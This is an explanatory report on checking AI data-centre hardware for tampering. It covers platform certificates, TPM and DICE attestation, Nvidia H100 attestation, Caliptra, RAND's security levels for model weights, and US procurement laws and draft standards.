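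A server already in use is harder to handle. Switching it off erases its working memory, which may contain traces of the attack, but leaving it on gives the implant more time. Disconnecting it from the network while keeping the power on is often a reasonable compromise, though an implant might have its own radio or be designed to erase itself when it loses contact. The operator should choose this procedure in advance. It should also revoke the server's certificate, replace every key and password the server held, and assume an attacker may have copied any model weights in its memory. Staff should discuss the case over channels the server could not reach.

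### Copying the method without Apple's design files

Most AI companies buy servers that somebody else designed, and they have neither the design files nor a server they know is unaltered. They can still compare the servers in a delivery with one another, but this won't reveal tampering if somebody has altered the whole batch in the same way, and it produces false alarms when the maker has used two versions of a board.

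Buying a few reference servers through an unrelated reseller would help against interdiction, since an attacker who intercepted the main order would probably not have touched them. It would not help against factory tampering, because both sets would come from the same production line.

A large customer could contractually require the maker to photograph each board before closing the case, send the images separately, and supply a list of approved substitute parts. The maker might also share its design files with an independent laboratory. A small buyer is unlikely to get such terms and depends on the records the maker already provides. NIST, the US standards agency, has demonstrated a way to check a computer's internal components, but the method relies on the vendor storing the necessary information in each device.

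Any buyer can take its own images of a server when it arrives. These images cannot reveal earlier tampering, but the buyer can compare the machine with them after a repair or an unexplained visit to the data centre. This comparison does not require the maker's design files.

### Protections that keep working after the inspection

Apple assumes that an altered server may still pass inspection, so it also limits the data such a server could expose, an approach it calls target diffusion. A request passes through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Apple, and the part of the request that Apple uses for routing does not identify the user. The user's device encrypts the request for only a small group of servers. If each group had ten of 10,000 servers, one altered server could decrypt at most about one request in a thousand, and the attacker could not choose which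 users' requests those were.

Apple's method protects users' data much better than it would protect a company's model. Every server that answers requests needs some or all of the model's weights, so a thief who wants the weights may not care which users a server handles. An AI company that copied the method would still need other controls on the weights, such as limits on outgoing traffic.

Silicon is transparent to infrared light, which an attacker can exploit to steal secrets from a chip while it is running. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* describes an attack of this kind on the company's older 7-Series FPGAs, which could expose the contents of the encrypted files that configure their circuits. The attacker needs full access to the back of the silicon and specialised laboratory equipment. AMD advises customers at higher risk to consider enclosures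 that reveal or respond to tampering.

In November 2026 AMD announced the Versal TR series, chips with built-in protection from physical attacks. According to the press release in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, a second piece of silicon with sensors covers the entire back of the main one, and the chip won't start if somebody tampers with this cover or removes it. The chips can also detect glitches, brief electrical disturbances that an attacker might use to make a chip skip a security check.

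The protection applies to three versions of AMD's Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2, the 2VE3358TR, 2VE3558TR and 2VE3858TR, which combine processors, AI circuits and programmable logic in one package. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists the intended markets as defence, critical infrastructure, data centre networking and financial technology. AMD expects to supply samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028. The announcement does not cover AMD's EPYC server processors or its Instinct GPUs, so an AI operator is more likely to encounter the new chips in network equipment than in the accelerators that run its models.

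A protected chip also cannot detect an implant added elsewhere on the board. AMD approaches that problem differently in another product, Versal Premium Gen 2. ServeTheHome (2026) reported from the Hot Chips conference that AMD had planned for attackers who tap the connections between chips or swap a network, storage or accelerator card. The chip can encrypt its links to other devices, and its memory protection uses rolling counters, which can expose replayed data.

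## Checking a delivered server against its maker's signed records

Few buyers can compare a server with its factory photographs, as Apple does, but many can check its parts against a list the maker signed at the factory. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how NIST built a working demonstration of this method. Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Intel and the drive maker Seagate supplied equipment. NIST started with laptops, then added servers, and published instructions so others could copy the system.

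### What the maker signs and what the buyer checks

A platform certificate is the maker's signed list of one machine's components. To prevent anyone from using it for a different machine, the maker ties it to a security chip in the machine, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM holds a private key that never leaves the chip, and a matching public key that anyone may know. The TPM's manufacturer signs a certificate for the public key, and the platform certificate refers to that certificate. The list is then valid only for the machine that contains that TPM.

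After assembling a PowerEdge R650 server, for example, Dell's factory collects data on the server's components. The server's BMC, which Dell calls iDRAC, creates another key pair and keeps the private key. Dell then signs a certificate that contains the component list and the identities of the BMC and the TPM.

When the server arrives, the buyer runs Dell's checking tool. The tool first checks that Dell signed the certificate and that nobody has changed it since. It then challenges the BMC to prove that it holds the private key, which would expose a genuine certificate copied from another server. If either check fails, the tool stops before it checks the components. Otherwise it takes an inventory of the server, compares it with the signed list, and reports a "Mismatch" for any listed component that somebody has removed or swapped. A log shows what the factory installed and what the tool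 found.

The tool needs no network connection, so an operator can run it before connecting the server to anything. Boyens and colleagues recommend keeping a new machine on an isolated network until it passes. Intel's version stores the record outside the machine. The buyer enters the serial number on a website and downloads the certificate and a file of part, batch and lot numbers. An operator who finds one altered component could use the batch numbers to look for others.

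The format comes from the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020), an industry standard. Every certificate must identify the TPM, the manufacturer, the model and the signer. The component list is optional, and the standard classes it among properties not related to security. A maker can therefore issue a valid certificate that would not reveal a swapped network card. The current version, published in January 2026, still describes the list as something a certificate "can contain", so a buyer has to ask for it.

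### A replaced network card

Suppose that a worker in a courier's warehouse replaces a server's network card with one that has altered firmware. On arrival, the buyer's check might produce this result (the numbers are invented):

| Component | Signed record | Found on arrival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM certificate | 71C4 | 71C4 | Match |
| Motherboard | MB-2208 | MB-2208 | Match |
| Drive | DR-0937 | DR-0937 | Match |
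| Network card | NC-5519 | NC-8830 | Mismatch |

The mismatch shows that the server no longer has the card on the factory's list, but not who replaced the card or whether the replacement is harmful. A reseller may have fitted a different card to fill an order. The operator should keep the server isolated and ask the maker and the reseller for a record of the change. If neither has one, the operator should treat the server as evidence.

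The same mismatch appears after a legitimate repair. Under the 2020 standard, a company that changes a machine can issue a delta certificate, a signed supplement that lists only the changes. In this example, it would list NC-5519 as removed and NC-8830 as added, and identify the original certificate. The checking software applies these changes to the original list, and the server passes. If a technician later replaces the drive, a second delta certificate refers to the first, so the buyer can follow every recorded change back to the factory.

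If a server's TPM is replaced, the server needs a new platform certificate. A delta certificate cannot cover the change, because the original certificate depends on the old TPM. Replacing a motherboard that has the TPM on it can also make a new platform certificate necessary.

NIST tried three ways of recording repairs. For some laptops, it used delta certificates. For Dell's servers, Dell's technicians used special tools to make a new component list, which Dell signed. With Intel's system, the owner's administrator uploaded the new configuration, and Intel regenerated the record.

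With any of these methods, the operator could accidentally approve a tampered component. If somebody had secretly swapped the drive a month before the network card failed, a fresh inventory taken after the repair would record both changes as legitimate. The operator can avoid this by checking the server against the old record just before the repair. After the repair, only the repaired component should differ from that record. A second employee should also approve the new record, since a dishonest technician could otherwise sign for a card they had altered.

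NIST's tests only simulated component swaps. NIST gave Intel's tool the record of a different machine and then the wrong certificate, and the tool rejected both. In another test, it changed the virtual hardware of a simulated computer, and the monitoring software detected the change. The comparison therefore works, but Boyens and colleagues stress that the project was not a red-team exercise, so it did not test how the tools would perform against someone trying to deceive them. Some of the software was also a prototype not meant for everyday use.

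### Replacing a serial number with a secret

A more careful attacker than the warehouse worker in the example could program the new network card to report the original's serial number, NC-5519, because a card reports its serial number as ordinary data. The number would then be correct even though the card had been replaced. The inventory also depends on the firmware that reports it. NIST started some machines from a clean operating system over the network, which keeps malware in the installed system from changing the result, but a compromised BMC could still report the original card.

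A component can prove its identity only if it has a secret that an attacker cannot copy. During manufacture, each chip gets a different random number, stored in fuses that nobody can reset. The chip uses this number to calculate a private key and the matching public key. The maker then signs a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip.

To check the chip, the buyer's computer sends it a new random number, called a nonce, and the chip signs it with the private key. A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows why a recording of an old answer is no use. Suppose the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. If the nonce is 5, the chip raises it to the power of 7, divides by 33 and sends back the remainder:

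5^7 mod 33 = 14

The buyer's computer raises the answer to the power of 3 and again takes the remainder:

14^3 mod 33 = 5

The result matches the nonce, so the signature is valid. An attacker could record the answer, 14, and build a counterfeit that repeats it. But if the next nonce is 7, the right answer is 28. The counterfeit sends 14, the buyer's computer gets 5 instead of 7, and the check fails. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, but real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long.

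In the NIST demonstration, Intel's software sent Seagate's drives a timestamp to check their identity and a random 16-byte nonce to check their firmware. The nonce is safer because timestamps are predictable. Somebody who had a genuine drive for an afternoon might get it to sign next month's timestamps and store the answers in a counterfeit. With 2^128 possible nonces, they could not store enough answers to have any real chance of holding the right one.

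### Measuring each stage of start-up

A valid signature shows which chip produced it, but a genuine network card with altered firmware still has its secret and can therefore still produce a valid signature. The buyer also needs to know which firmware the card is running.

A computer starts in stages. A small program that nobody can change runs first and loads a second program, which loads a third, and so on up to the operating system. In a measured start-up, each stage computes the hash of the next before handing over control. The TPM combines these measurements in a register:

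new value = hash(old value, measurement)

The register resets to zero each time the computer restarts. Software can add a measurement to it but cannot set it to a chosen value.

A simplified hash shows the effect of altering one stage. It multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits.

| Stage | Clean measurement | Register | Measurement with altered boot loader | Register |
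|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Boot loader | 45 | 29 | 46 | 30 |
| Operating system | 30 | 33 | 30 | 40 |

The buyer expects 33 but gets 40. The altered boot loader cannot remove its own measurement, because the boot firmware recorded it before the boot loader ran. It could still try to make the final value match by giving a false measurement for the operating system. This is easy with the toy hash, where a measurement of 23 would bring the register to 33, but finding a measurement that produces the expected value is not practical with a real hash such as SHA-256.

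At the end, the TPM signs the register's value together with the buyer's nonce, so an attacker cannot replay a signed value from before the alteration. The first program to run is this method's root of trust, so an attacker who controls it can record clean measurements for altered firmware.

Many smaller chips have no TPM. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), another Trusted Computing Group standard, lets them build the measurements into their keys. When the chip starts, its unchangeable first program combines the device secret with a measurement of the next program. Each later stage does the same:

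new secret = hash(old secret, measurement of the next program)

The chip derives its keys from these secrets. If somebody alters the firmware, the chip produces a different key, which doesn't match the certificate for the approved version. The altered firmware cannot calculate the old key, because the first program blocks access to the device secret before handing over control. A legitimate update changes the key too, so the chip has a longer-lived identity key that can sign a certificate for each new key. A draft revision of the standard, the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), went out for public comment in July.

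### How an Nvidia GPU proves its identity

A server contains parts from many makers, so it needs a common way to check them. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the standards body DMTF, defines messages that one component can use to request another's certificates, send it a nonce, request signed measurements and set up an encrypted connection. In 2022, Boyens and colleagues named SPDM as a likely future addition to the NIST system.

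Nvidia uses SPDM in its H100 GPU but publishes few details of the GPU's security system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 conference paper by Gu, Valdez and colleagues, therefore reconstructs the system from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages. Each H100 has an identity key in its fuses. When the GPU starts, it combines a secret from the fuses with measurements of its firmware to derive a separate attestation key, much as in DICE. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

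A program in the customer's protected virtual machine then checks the GPU in four steps:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates from the GPU and its driver, running from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It substitutes its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
2. It verifies the signatures and asks Nvidia's online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
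3. It requests a signed report from the GPU, which contains 64 measurements of items such as firmware and settings.
4. It downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for that driver and firmware version, and compares them with the report.

If everything matches, the customer can let the GPU start work. A match is good evidence that the GPU is genuine and runs firmware that Nvidia approved. It doesn't show what that firmware does, because most of it is secret. It also doesn't cover the rest of the server, which is why TEE.fail could combine a genuine GPU report with forged evidence about the machine. The check relies on two online services, so an operator that keeps its cluster off the internet has to bring in their responses some other way and decide how old a revocation check it will accept.

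The GPU and its driver also use SPDM to agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys to protect the data they exchange. Most of the data passing through an interposer in the GPU's slot should therefore be encrypted. But Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypted the contents of its commands and left most of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable. An attacker could tell which operations were in progress, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers reported this to Nvidia. They tested only the H100, and the driver's code suggests that Nvidia has since moved some of these security tasks to a different processor in its newer Blackwell GPUs.

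If the original network card in the earlier example had its own key, the same kinds of check could catch a more careful attacker, though not one who left the card alone.

| What the attacker did | Component list | Signed nonce | Signed firmware measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted another card with its own serial number | Mismatch | Fails to match the original key | May look normal |
| Fitted a card that reports the old serial number | Match | Fails to match the original key | May look normal |
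| Rewrote the original card's firmware | Match | Passes | Mismatch |
| Added an interposer that only listens | Match | Passes | Match |

### Caliptra, an open design for chip identity

Checking a server would be easier if all its chips proved their identity in the same way. Caliptra, an open design backed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is meant to make this possible. It is a block of circuitry, with its own firmware, that a chip maker can build into a larger chip. The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, calls for makers to use the design unmodified. The block stores measurements of the code the chip starts, and signs them with keys derived through DICE. Anyone can inspect the source code for flaws, which is impossible with most of Nvidia's system. But a flaw that everybody missed could affect chips from several makers.

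Caliptra is also better placed than a separate security chip on the circuit board. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass a separate chip with an interposer, for example on the connection to the firmware memory, where Hudson put his Supermicro implant. The interposer could supply clean code when the security chip checks the firmware and altered code when the processor runs it. Caliptra measures code inside the chip that runs it, so an attacker would find it much harder to have one version measured and another run.

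The first version focused on processors, GPUs, network cards and data centre drives. Version 2 also covers BMCs, memory modules and power supplies, which have often lacked a strong identity.

It is unclear which AI chips already contain Caliptra. None of the four backers appears to have published a list, and a company can support the project without using the design in its current products. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that future chips would eventually need it for their makers to sell to Microsoft and Google. Such a requirement would be a strong incentive to adopt it, but the prediction is not evidence that any chip now on sale has it. The H100's attestation runs on Nvidia's own security processors. A buyer who wants Caliptra should ask the maker about each model and request a sample of its signed measurements.

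### Why Google and Microsoft need the chip makers' help

Google and Microsoft buy enough hardware to demand information that smaller customers would never get, yet they cannot check the hardware by themselves. Their engineers gave "Can't do it alone" as the last of four points in "Trustworthy Ingestion of Secure Silicon", a talk at a NIST workshop on 27 January 2026. According to NIST's summary of the talk, *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026) said that cloud customers rely on the provider's hardware to keep their data private and intact, so the provider must verify that the hardware is authentic.

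A cloud company can send a chip a nonce and verify the signature it returns without anyone's help. But an attacker can generate a key pair too, so the company needs the maker's certificate or a list of keys from the factory to confirm that the key belongs to a chip from the real production line. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* describes a service that receives such a list from the manufacturing process and approves a chip only if its key is on the list. Anyone who can add a key to the list can therefore get a fake chip approved.

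The company also needs the expected hash of every firmware version, and evidence of what happened to each chip before delivery. Microsoft wants to verify the history of its servers from factory to production use, and to trace their components back to the manufacture of the silicon. Much of that history takes place at other firms. Microsoft may have no contract with the company that packaged a chip for one of its suppliers, and no way to require that company to keep or share records.

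According to GlobalPlatform's *Semiconductor Supply Chain Traceability at NIST* (2026), NIST wanted the workshop to include companies that buy chips as well as those that make them. AMD, Intel, Micron and Qualcomm joined a panel discussion there, as did Synopsys and Siemens EDA, which make chip design software.

### Copied keys and dishonest signers

A key identifies a chip only if nobody else has a copy. If a factory computer generates the device secret and sends it to the chip, an employee who records it can build a second chip that answers every challenge correctly. CHIPS Alliance calls security at this stage critical but leaves it outside the Caliptra specification. Caliptra scrambles the stored secret with a key built into the circuitry, which makes it harder to plant a false secret. It would be safer still for the chip to generate its own secret, so that no factory computer held it.

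An operator might notice a copy if two chips with the same identity appeared in its data centres. But an attacker could destroy the original or let it go to another customer, and no buyer can see every other buyer's records. Caliptra offers a better defence by letting the new owner add random data to the chip and create a second identity that depends on it. Someone who knows only the factory secret cannot calculate this second identity. The owner first has to be sure the chip is genuine, or the new identity may go to the copy.

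An employee who controls the maker's signing system could issue a valid certificate for an altered server without copying the signing key. The certificate would list the attacker's network card among the server's parts. Requiring several people to take part in each signing, as Apple does, makes this harder.

The Trusted Computing Group allows any organisation to issue a platform certificate and lets whoever checks the certificate decide which issuers to trust. If an operator accepted any valid signature, an attacker could set up a company and sign certificates for hardware it had tampered with. The operator should therefore keep its list of trusted issuers short. For example, it could accept original certificates only from the server's maker, and delta certificates only from its own hardware team and one repair company.

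Cloud customers get some protection when one company makes the chip and another runs the data centre, because a fraud might require both companies' help. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* notes that the situation is less simple now that more cloud companies make their own chips. If one company designs the chip, signs its certificate and runs the server, the customer has no independent party to rely on. An outside auditor could provide some independent assurance by examining the signing process.

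### Missing reference values and parts that never answer

A signed firmware measurement is of little use without a trustworthy value to compare it with. In the NIST demonstration, the team received the expected values for Seagate's drives directly, and the checking tool included them. An AI operator may have components from a dozen makers, and would need a current, signed list of expected values from each. NSA's *TCG Component RIM* describes a standard file format for reference values for parts such as graphics adapters and microprocessors, with support for SPDM. But each maker still has to publish the values and update them whenever it releases new firmware.

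If a maker publishes nothing, the operator can record each component's measurements on arrival and look for later changes. NIST used Eclypsium's software this way. As with images taken on arrival, earlier tampering would become part of the baseline. Comparing many identical components might still expose it if the attacker had altered only some of them. If 9,990 of 10,000 network cards share a firmware hash and ten have a different one, the operator should examine those ten first, though they may just have an older version. Unlike an X-ray, this check is practical to run on every server, so altering only a few would not help an attacker avoid it.

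Resistors, connectors and simple cables cannot store a key, so they have no identity to check. Inventory software finds components by querying them or by reading what the firmware has recorded, so it will miss an added circuit that does not respond. Hudson's implant replaced a resistor, which a platform certificate would not normally list. A memory interposer can pass the module's identity through unchanged, so that the inventory still shows the right module in the right slot.

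NIST deliberately left out any protection that a customer cannot verify electronically. Some of HP's laptops in the demonstration did have a sensor that disabled the machine when somebody removed the cover. Like Apple's tamper switch, the sensor can reveal an intrusion even if the added part is silent, but finding the part still requires a physical inspection.

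## What security standards and US law ask of AI hardware buyers

Most of the checks described so far are optional. The US laws that bind hardware buyers mainly concern who made the equipment, and the documents that call for inspecting it are voluntary.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, describes how an AI company could protect its models from theft. It draws on interviews with about 30 experts and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the one before.

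| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their people, time and maximum budget | What it asks about hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Modern devices with a root of trust |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | A review of suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Servers and peripherals only from reviewed, reputable suppliers |
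| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in most operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | An audit of the hardware's source code |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Continuously vetted suppliers, and frequent inspection of every device on the isolated network |

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. One category is supply-chain attacks, which can come through anything an organisation buys, from GPUs and security keys to the wiring in its walls. Most of RAND's examples involve software. One of the few hardware examples is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. American and German intelligence secretly bought the company, which gave them access to dozens of countries' messages.

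RAND asked its experts to score how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. They largely agreed about ordinary hacking but gave very different answers on supply-chain attacks. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it protects against. Rules on where to buy hardware first appear at SL3, which suggests RAND thought a well-funded criminal group or an insider, and not only a state, might tamper with hardware.

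Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, that experts considered hardware compromise much harder for the two weakest classes of attacker, because it takes physical access, contacts at a manufacturer or a long-running operation. But even an amateur with $1,000 could buy several O.MG cables. RAND counts a planted cable as a physical attack, so a company that aims only for SL1 or SL2 should still control its cables.

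The hardware rules at SL3 would provide evidence about the supplier, and the source-code audit at SL4 would do so about the design. RAND acknowledged in 2024 that network cards and GPUs were a particularly large gap. An audit could find a flaw in a network card's firmware but would not reveal that a courier had swapped the card.

Only SL5 calls for repeated inspection of every device, and only on the isolated network that holds the weights. Staff would look for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables, for example once a week. If that network had 10,000 servers and each inspection took ten minutes, weekly inspections would occupy about 42 people full time. Ten minutes is too short to compare a circuit board with a reference image, so the inspections would catch a crude implant but not a chip the size of a grain of rice.

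RAND said in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5. SL5 also requires enclosures that meet Security Level 6 of FIPS 140-3, a federal standard for cryptographic equipment. The standard has only four levels, so this requirement is impossible to write into a contract.

The levels cover theft of the weights, and RAND explicitly leaves out protecting a model from alteration or keeping it running. A company could therefore meet a level without having planned for a trojan that changes its model's answers. RAND does plan for individual defences to fail. It asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each should hold even if an attacker has defeated all the others. An attacker whose tampered server passed every inspection would still have to get the weights past the limits on outgoing data.

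### When the secret is small enough to whisper

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. These are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, screens and people's heads. They are also much smaller, so even an implant with a slow radio could send out a training recipe of a few pages in seconds.

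This may explain why the report calls for more physical checks, and earlier ones. At its third level, staff periodically take apart a sample of sensitive devices and look for hidden radios, storage or keystroke recorders. This gives direct evidence about only the devices they inspect, so they could miss tampering in the rest.

At the fourth level, a company needs independent verification that nobody tampered with its hardware in transit. But the report allows the hardware vendor to do the verifying, and a vendor is not really independent. Elsewhere, the report says that makers and delivery firms may not know about tampering in transit, so a vendor could honestly certify a server that somebody altered after it left the factory. The report also does not specify a test or a detection rate.

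The fourth level also requires companies to replace critical hardware on a short cycle, which would remove any implant in the old machines. However, each replacement is a new delivery that somebody could intercept, so the rule helps only if the company checks the new machines at least as well as the old ones.

At the fifth level, different parts of the organisation buy through separate channels, from different vendors or factories where possible. Suppose that each channel has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. With one channel, the chance that an attacker gets in is 10%. With two, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to

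1 − 0.9^2 = 19%

but the chance that both are compromised falls to 0.1^2 = 1%. Separate channels therefore protect a secret that the company has split between two groups, because the thief needs both halves. They make things worse if each group has a full copy of the weights, because the thief needs only one. A company that holds both kinds of secret should not apply the same purchasing rule to all its servers.

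### A proposed standard for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements that a company could follow. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an overlay, a list of additions and changes to NIST's published security controls, so a company that uses those controls can see what it would have to add. For the hardware supply chain, the standard refers to NIST SP 800-161, a general guide to identifying, assessing and reducing supply-chain risks.

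SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture* bases its physical rules on those for the rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. It divides a site into Red Zones, where staff may store or process protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. All the protected network's hardware must be in a Red Zone. The intelligence rules that apply depend on whether the company is mainly worried about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage. This is an improvement on RAND's levels, since tampered hardware can be used for either theft or sabotage.

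The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Hardware could be the hardest part. A company can change its passwords and move its staff in six months, but most of its servers will be ones it bought earlier. If nobody kept custody records or took images when those servers arrived, the company can't create them afterwards. A company that might want SL5 later should therefore start collecting this evidence with its next order.

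### NIST's draft and the proposals from IAPS

In July 2026 NIST published a draft of Special Publication 800-239, its first analysis of threats to AI data centres. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, warn that states and other attackers target servers, accelerators and network equipment to install backdoors, steal designs or prepare sabotage. They describe the AI hardware supply chain as "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured" and blame the rush to meet demand. They rank threats to firmware, including that of BMCs, network cards and GPUs, among the most serious an AI data centre faces.

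But the draft covers only the computing environment, leaving the supply chain, the building, the power and cooling systems, and the staff to a separate initiative. It therefore contains a warning about hardware backdoors but no instructions for checking a delivery. The comment period closed on 25 September 2026. NIST intends the analysis as groundwork for later guidelines, and its use is voluntary outside the federal government.

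Guo and Tomlinson recommend a root of trust and confidential computing, two defences relevant to tampered hardware. They say confidential computing keeps data from the data centre's own operators. That overstates its protection, because university researchers defeated it on Intel and AMD servers with interposers that cost less than $1,000. The final version should tell buyers which physical attacks the technology does not protect against.

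According to the draft, hardware in a large AI data centre fails daily, sometimes hourly, and many defective chips pass their makers' tests and occasionally give wrong answers without warning. This would help a saboteur, because an operator who sees a wrong answer will reasonably replace the chip, discarding any evidence of tampering.

The draft is a step towards the first of IAPS's four recommendations, that NIST develop a security standard specifically for AI data centres. The standard would start with current good practice and add protection against states in later phases. Governments could then require it when they buy computing or approve exports of AI chips, and companies could use it to show insurers and customers how secure they are.

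The second recommendation is to fund research that the market neglects. IAPS suggests that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, create two programme manager posts, one for AI hardware security and one for the physical supply chain. It also suggests prizes and grants for small firms.

Third, IAPS wants AI companies and governments to share information about security incidents and near misses. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker had no link to a foreign government. For tampered hardware, sharing could help more than any single inspection rule. A company that finds an altered network card can send the others the card's batch number and a picture of the alteration so they can check their own racks.

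The last proposal is to identify data centre components made in China and move their production elsewhere. The Commerce Department would map the supply chains and discourage Chinese parts through import rules and export licences. IAPS considers Chinese-made components especially risky, but accepts that attackers could also tamper with products made in other countries.

One of the IAPS report's two authors also led RAND's 2026 study, so the report and the study are not fully independent. Both rely mostly on expert judgement because there are few public cases of tampered data centre hardware.

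### Section 1513 and the bans on named suppliers

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, could make some of these ideas compulsory. It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover risks including supply-chain threats, tampering and theft. The department must then add the requirements to its procurement rules, so that they apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it.

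The law gave the department 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to update Congress on its progress. A contractor has to act only when the requirements appear in its contract, and an AI company with no defence work has no duty under Section 1513. The section also leaves the tests to be set in the framework, so the department could ask for a signed component record for every server or accept a supplier's written assurance.

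Two older laws are more specific, but they concern suppliers. Section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019 bars federal agencies from buying certain telecommunications and surveillance equipment made by five Chinese companies, including Huawei and ZTE. It also bars agencies from contracting with companies that rely on such equipment, even for work unrelated to the contract. A cloud company that wants federal customers therefore has a strong reason to keep Huawei switches out of its data centres.

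Starting in December 2027, Section 5949 of the act for fiscal 2023 will similarly bar agencies from buying electronic products that contain chips from three Chinese companies: SMIC, which makes processors and other logic chips, and YMTC and CXMT, which make memory. Server makers that sell to the government will have to find out who made the small chips on their boards as well as the main ones.

A government can order a company under its control to add a backdoor to every unit or hand over its signing keys. These bans protect buyers from both risks by excluding such companies.

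A supplier's nationality is only indirect evidence about a particular machine. The bugged typewriters in Moscow and the Cisco equipment in the NSA's photograph were American-made, and Crypto AG's customers bought from neutral Switzerland. The BadRAM attack changes a few bytes on a memory module, so a ban on CXMT's memory chips would not prevent it. Conversely, most of a banned company's products may be harmless.

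### What a parts list can show

A hardware bill of materials lists the components in a product, often with their makers and places of manufacture. In September 2023, a public-private task force led by CISA published a framework for these lists that sets out a common format and details a buyer might request. Nextgov's *CISA task force aims to improve supply chain security with new hardware standards* (2023) describes the framework as a way to standardise how sellers and buyers communicate about hardware.

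*CISA supply chain task force releases Hardware Bill of Materials framework* (Friedman, 2023) describes the framework as voluntary and the lists as only one of many recommended checks. The framework also acknowledges that existing formats did not transfer easily between organisations, which matters to a buyer with servers from several makers who would need to search all the lists at once.

A parts list helps in at least three ways. A server maker can search it for chips from SMIC, YMTC or CXMT before the 2027 ban begins. If a power-control chip maker's factory is found to be compromised, an operator can look up which of its own servers contain that maker's chips. An inspector who sees an unfamiliar chip in an X-ray can check whether the design includes one there.

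However, such a list usually describes a product rather than a particular machine, so it is good evidence of what the maker intended to build but weak evidence of what arrived. If a courier replaces a network card, the list will still name the original model. Even the signed, machine-specific records that NIST tested with Dell and others can miss an added part that never responds to queries.

### Which documents ask for evidence about each machine

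| Document | Binding? | Whom it covers | Evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, five levels for weights | No | AI companies that choose to use it | Supplier at SL3, design at SL4, supplier and every device on the isolated network at SL5 |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, five levels for insights | No | AI companies that choose to use it | Selected devices from level 3, delivery route at level 4, separate suppliers at level 5 |
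| SL5 Task Force, proposed standard | No | AI companies aiming for SL5 | Supply-chain controls based on NIST SP 800-161 |
| Guo and Tomlinson, draft SP 800-239 | No | Federal agencies and anyone else who chooses to use it | None about deliveries, since the supply chain is left to separate work |
| CISA, hardware parts lists | No | Buyers and sellers of hardware | Design |
| Section 1513 | Yes, on the Defense Department; on contractors through their contracts | Companies that supply or host AI for the department | Left to the department's framework |
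| Section 889 | Yes | Federal agencies and their contractors | Supplier |
| Section 5949 | Yes, from December 2027 | Federal agencies and companies selling to them | Supplier of the chips |

Neither supplier ban requires anyone to examine a delivered server, so an agency could obey both and still install a machine that somebody had altered in a warehouse. Apple's inspection of every PCC server currently goes further than these laws explicitly require.

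### The price of stricter rules

Inspecting a server may cost less than the delay it causes. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI server costs $300,000 and is useful for four years, and that a thorough inspection costs $1,000 in labour and equipment time, or 0.3% of the price. If the inspection also keeps the server out of use for two weeks, the buyer loses about 1% of its useful life, worth roughly $2,900. For 10,000 servers, the inspections would cost $10 million and the delay about $29 million. Companies competing to train the next model may value two weeks far more highly than this.

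The delay depends heavily on the kind of evidence, because electronic checks of components and firmware are much quicker than scans and teardowns. A rule requiring electronic checks on every server, and physical inspection only of those that hold model weights or encryption keys, would cause much less delay than one that sent every server to a laboratory.

Supplier rules have different drawbacks. Few companies make advanced AI accelerators, and a short list of approved sellers would give buyers even less choice over price and delivery dates. It would also concentrate the risk, because an attacker who got into one approved factory could reach most of the industry. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want separate suppliers for this reason, but RAND's SL5 calls for a small number of highly trusted ones, and a buyer of AI accelerators may be unable to do both.

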